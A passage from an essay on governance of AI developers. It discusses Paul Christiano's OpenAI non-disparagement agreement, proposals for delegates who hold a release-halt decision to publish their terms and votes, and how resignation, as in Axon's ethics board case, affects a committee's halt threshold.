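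The statement gives some support to both sides. Christiano included OpenAI in his warning about the industry, but he also said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked people to judge developers by behavior and results they could verify from outside. Those who had relied on his opinion of OpenAI may now have to do more to assess the company themselves.

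Part of the suspicion of Christiano comes from an agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that OpenAI's terms barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. After these terms became public in 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticism. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among officials who might be bound by such terms, and asked anyone not bound by them to say so.

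When commenters raised the matter after his appointment to the board, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none, and he disagreed with his critics about the agreement's legal and practical effects. At least one commenter found his explanation reasonable. Without shares to lose, he had no financial reason to protect the company in his government job. But his silence left people wondering for more than two years whether a government official was free to criticize a company whose models he might have to assess.

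A developer could prevent such doubts by publishing the confidentiality terms of everyone who holds its halt decision. It could also let each member publish her vote and reasons after, say, thirty days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Managers may then be less candid with someone who can publish what they tell her, and some members may start writing for an audience. The delay and a narrow list of permitted omissions would reduce these problems without letting the company veto criticism.

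### Resignation

A delegate the company ignores can still resign. In 2022 nine members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project, but the board effectively ended.

Resigning can also make a committee less cautious, even if the member who leaves was always outvoted. In the earlier committee of five, with halt cutoffs of 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12%, a majority approves anything below 8%. If the strictest member resigns and the appointers replace her with someone whose cutoff is 10%, that threshold rises to 10%. A member who can publish her dissent and stay avoids this. She may still do better to resign if the company withholds evidence from her, because her presence would reassure outsiders about decisions she cannot check.
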